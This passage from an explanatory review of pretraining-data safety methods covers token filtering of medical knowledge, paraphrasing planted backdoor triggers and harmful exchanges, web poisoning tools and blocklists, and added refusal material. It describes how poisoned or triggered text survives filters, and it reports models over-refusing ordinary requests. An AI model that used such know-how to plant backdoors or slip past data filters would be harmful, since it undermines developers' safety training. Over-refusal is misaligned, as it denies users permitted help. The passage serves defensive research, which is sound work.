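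Removal had the largest effect in the medical experiment. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The researchers increased text in proportion to model size, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the size. A model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power would therefore have about 22 million parameters. The smallest in the series had 61 million, so the 1/7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation.

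The distribution of medical tokens helps explain the gap. About 40 percent of documents were up to one-tenth medical, 37 percent were more than that, and 23 percent had no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half of the tokens in these were medical. Document filtering therefore removed about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still left medical passages scattered through the corpus. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

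Token removal also made the lost knowledge harder to restore. After token removal, the largest model needed 13 times as much further training to match the unfiltered model on medical text as it did after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

The experiment did not include fictional frames. The token classifier uses the text on both sides of each token to tell, for example, whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term, so a surrounding story might still lower a passage's score. Medicine also has a distinctive vocabulary, so the results may not extend to false claims or bad behaviour.

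Removing segments of a few hundred words would be a compromise. The biology and general-harm filters described earlier already score documents in chunks, so a developer could delete only the flagged chunks. A false positive would then remove part of a book instead of the whole book. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on harmful text. The token experiment is somewhat encouraging, because classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels.

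### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve the prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes planted text. They inserted four kinds of text, each into at least 250 documents that had passed every quality filter. They split the documents into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

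| Planted text | Part the researchers looked for | Documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a trigger, answered with random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Question with a trigger, followed by an exact repetition | Repeated wording | 1.0% |
| Harmful request with a trigger, and an answer that complies | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful exchange | Harmful content | 70.0% |
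| Opinion that one company or product is better than another | Opinion | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing removed most text that depended on exact characters but preserved most of the meaning. Removing the trigger should prevent a backdoor. But at least 63 percent of the documents with harmful exchanges lost the trigger but kept the harmful content, and a model trained on them might become more willing to comply with any harmful request. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten text to test this.

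A faithful paraphrase of a story would probably preserve any instructions in it. If the developer scores pages after paraphrasing them, the encyclopaedic style could even help a harmful page pass the quality filter, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that this style raises quality scores.

Contextual rephrasing deliberately changes a page's message. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rewrite potentially harmful pages to explain their risks. They instructed it to put a disclaimer before sensitive ideas, explain why the material was sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read in isolation. The rewrites used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and totalled over 100 billion tokens.

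One original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short caption. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the place and the year.

The instruction about isolated sentences is probably more useful than the disclaimer, because in Mayne and colleagues' experiments negation within the sentence worked far better than separate warnings.

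This rewriting method is poorly suited to removing hazardous how-to knowledge, because the model is instructed to preserve useful facts. It also works only on pages that a classifier has flagged, so if the classifier misses a harmful passage in a long story, the passage stays as it was. Rewriting every page would avoid that problem, but rewriting a page usually takes much more computation than scoring it.

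### Checking where text came from

Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the pipeline. The revisions did not significantly improve the comments' chances of getting through it, presumably because the outcome depended mostly on the surrounding page. A defence against planted comments therefore needs to separate them from the page or use information about their source. The researchers propose several ways to do this but have not tested them.

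An extractor could remove readers' comments or send them through separate filters, so that a well-written article would no longer help a short comment below it pass. But an extractor that relied on HTML labels to identify comments would also remove many forum discussions.

Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. In Graf and colleagues' count, 79 percent of these pages used WordPress, a common program for running websites. Stricter default settings in WordPress, such as requiring an account or limiting how often someone can post, could reduce the problem before crawlers collect the pages.

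Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag pages with new comments. Common Crawl mostly revisits addresses it already has, so earlier copies should often be available. But people add innocent comments all the time, so a new comment is weak evidence of poisoning, though it might justify a closer check.

Lists of known poisoning sites would be easy to use, since most pipelines already have blocklists. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, and blocking the addresses that Reddit users had disclosed would have kept it out if done in time.

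Blocklists can't cover every source. Poison Fountain gives website owners instructions for forwarding crawlers' requests to its service, so its text can appear under the owners' addresses. Blocking those sites would also remove their genuine pages. Filters that match the text itself would need frequent updates, because Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Another tool, Slopinator, uploads faulty code to GitHub, and AI developers can hardly block all of GitHub.

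Source checks are useful against planted text. They would do little about a novel that contains accurate instructions and is posted on its publisher's own site, because nothing about the source is suspicious.

### Adding safety examples, and when to start

Developers can also try to offset harmful text by adding examples of good behaviour. Maini and colleagues added several kinds of text in turn and tested whether each resulting model complied with harmful requests, using the same test they gave their unfiltered and safe-only models.

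| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rephrased pages | 33.6% |
| Safe pages, rephrased pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| All of these and moral education | 20.0% |

For the refusals, a language model turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. The moral education texts present the same lessons as articles. Each row adds more synthetic text, so the table doesn't show whether the content or the amount made the difference. The table also measures willingness to help, not whether the model has dangerous knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* likewise found that adding good examples reduced harmful choices more than removing text about AI did.

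Maini and colleagues also inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text. Like a warning, the marker labels the text as harmful, but the program that generates the model's answers can also use it. At each step, the program calculates how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation and discards the half it is most likely to follow. With all the measures combined, the compliance rate fell to 8.4 percent.

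These measures could also make a model refuse harmless requests. The paper's introduction mentions a modest such effect, but a test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no apparent loss of helpfulness.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add this material. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rephrased pages, refusals and other safety material from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Until the material was added, the models trained only on safe pages.

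With ordinary text generation, the models that started receiving the material 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20 percent worked best. When the researchers used the marker to steer generation, starting immediately worked best. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe with ordinary generation before any later training.

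Starting earlier also means more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

Delay does more harm when the goal is to keep knowledge out of the model. In the medical experiment, starting token filtering 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer might therefore filter hazardous knowledge from the beginning but wait before adding refusals.

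### What heavier filtering can cost

Keeping only safe pages may reduce a model's general knowledge. Sam and colleagues' model trained only on safe pages scored 6.0 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the model that received the safety material from the start scored 12.7 percent. The average difference between the two across seven tests was only about one point. Another model, which received the material after 60 percent of training, scored 5.8 percent on TriviaQA, so adding the material late did not recover the lost knowledge.

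In the medical experiment, which tried to remove a whole subject, the token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly no more than about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their answers didn't indicate that the knowledge was missing. One described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Their scores in biology, which the researchers had wanted to preserve, also fell slightly. A filter for weapons knowledge would be narrower, but it would have the same problem where dangerous and useful biology overlap.

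None of these studies measured how much fiction or history a stricter harm filter would remove. Historical records seem to be at risk, since Maini and colleagues treated the Duluth page as text that needed rewriting. Deleting such pages would remove the record of the event along with the disturbing content.

Some harmful text in pretraining data also seems to make later safety training more effective. Sam and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li and others, as evidence that a model trained without such text may understand harmful content poorly and comply with harmful requests more readily. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites the same paper as finding that models with less toxic text in pretraining are worse at recognizing toxicity.

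Filtering out knowledge had a different effect. When the researchers trained their medical models to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers suggest that token removal helps because a model can easily distinguish familiar tokens from those it never trained on. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so a model needs to have seen how people use them to recognize it.

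Token filtering made finer distinctions harder for small models, which were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. That would make it difficult to permit questions about one and refuse questions about the other. The researchers suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a version with the missing knowledge. Since most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, a developer could later train a copy of the filtered model on the withheld text instead of training a second model from scratch.
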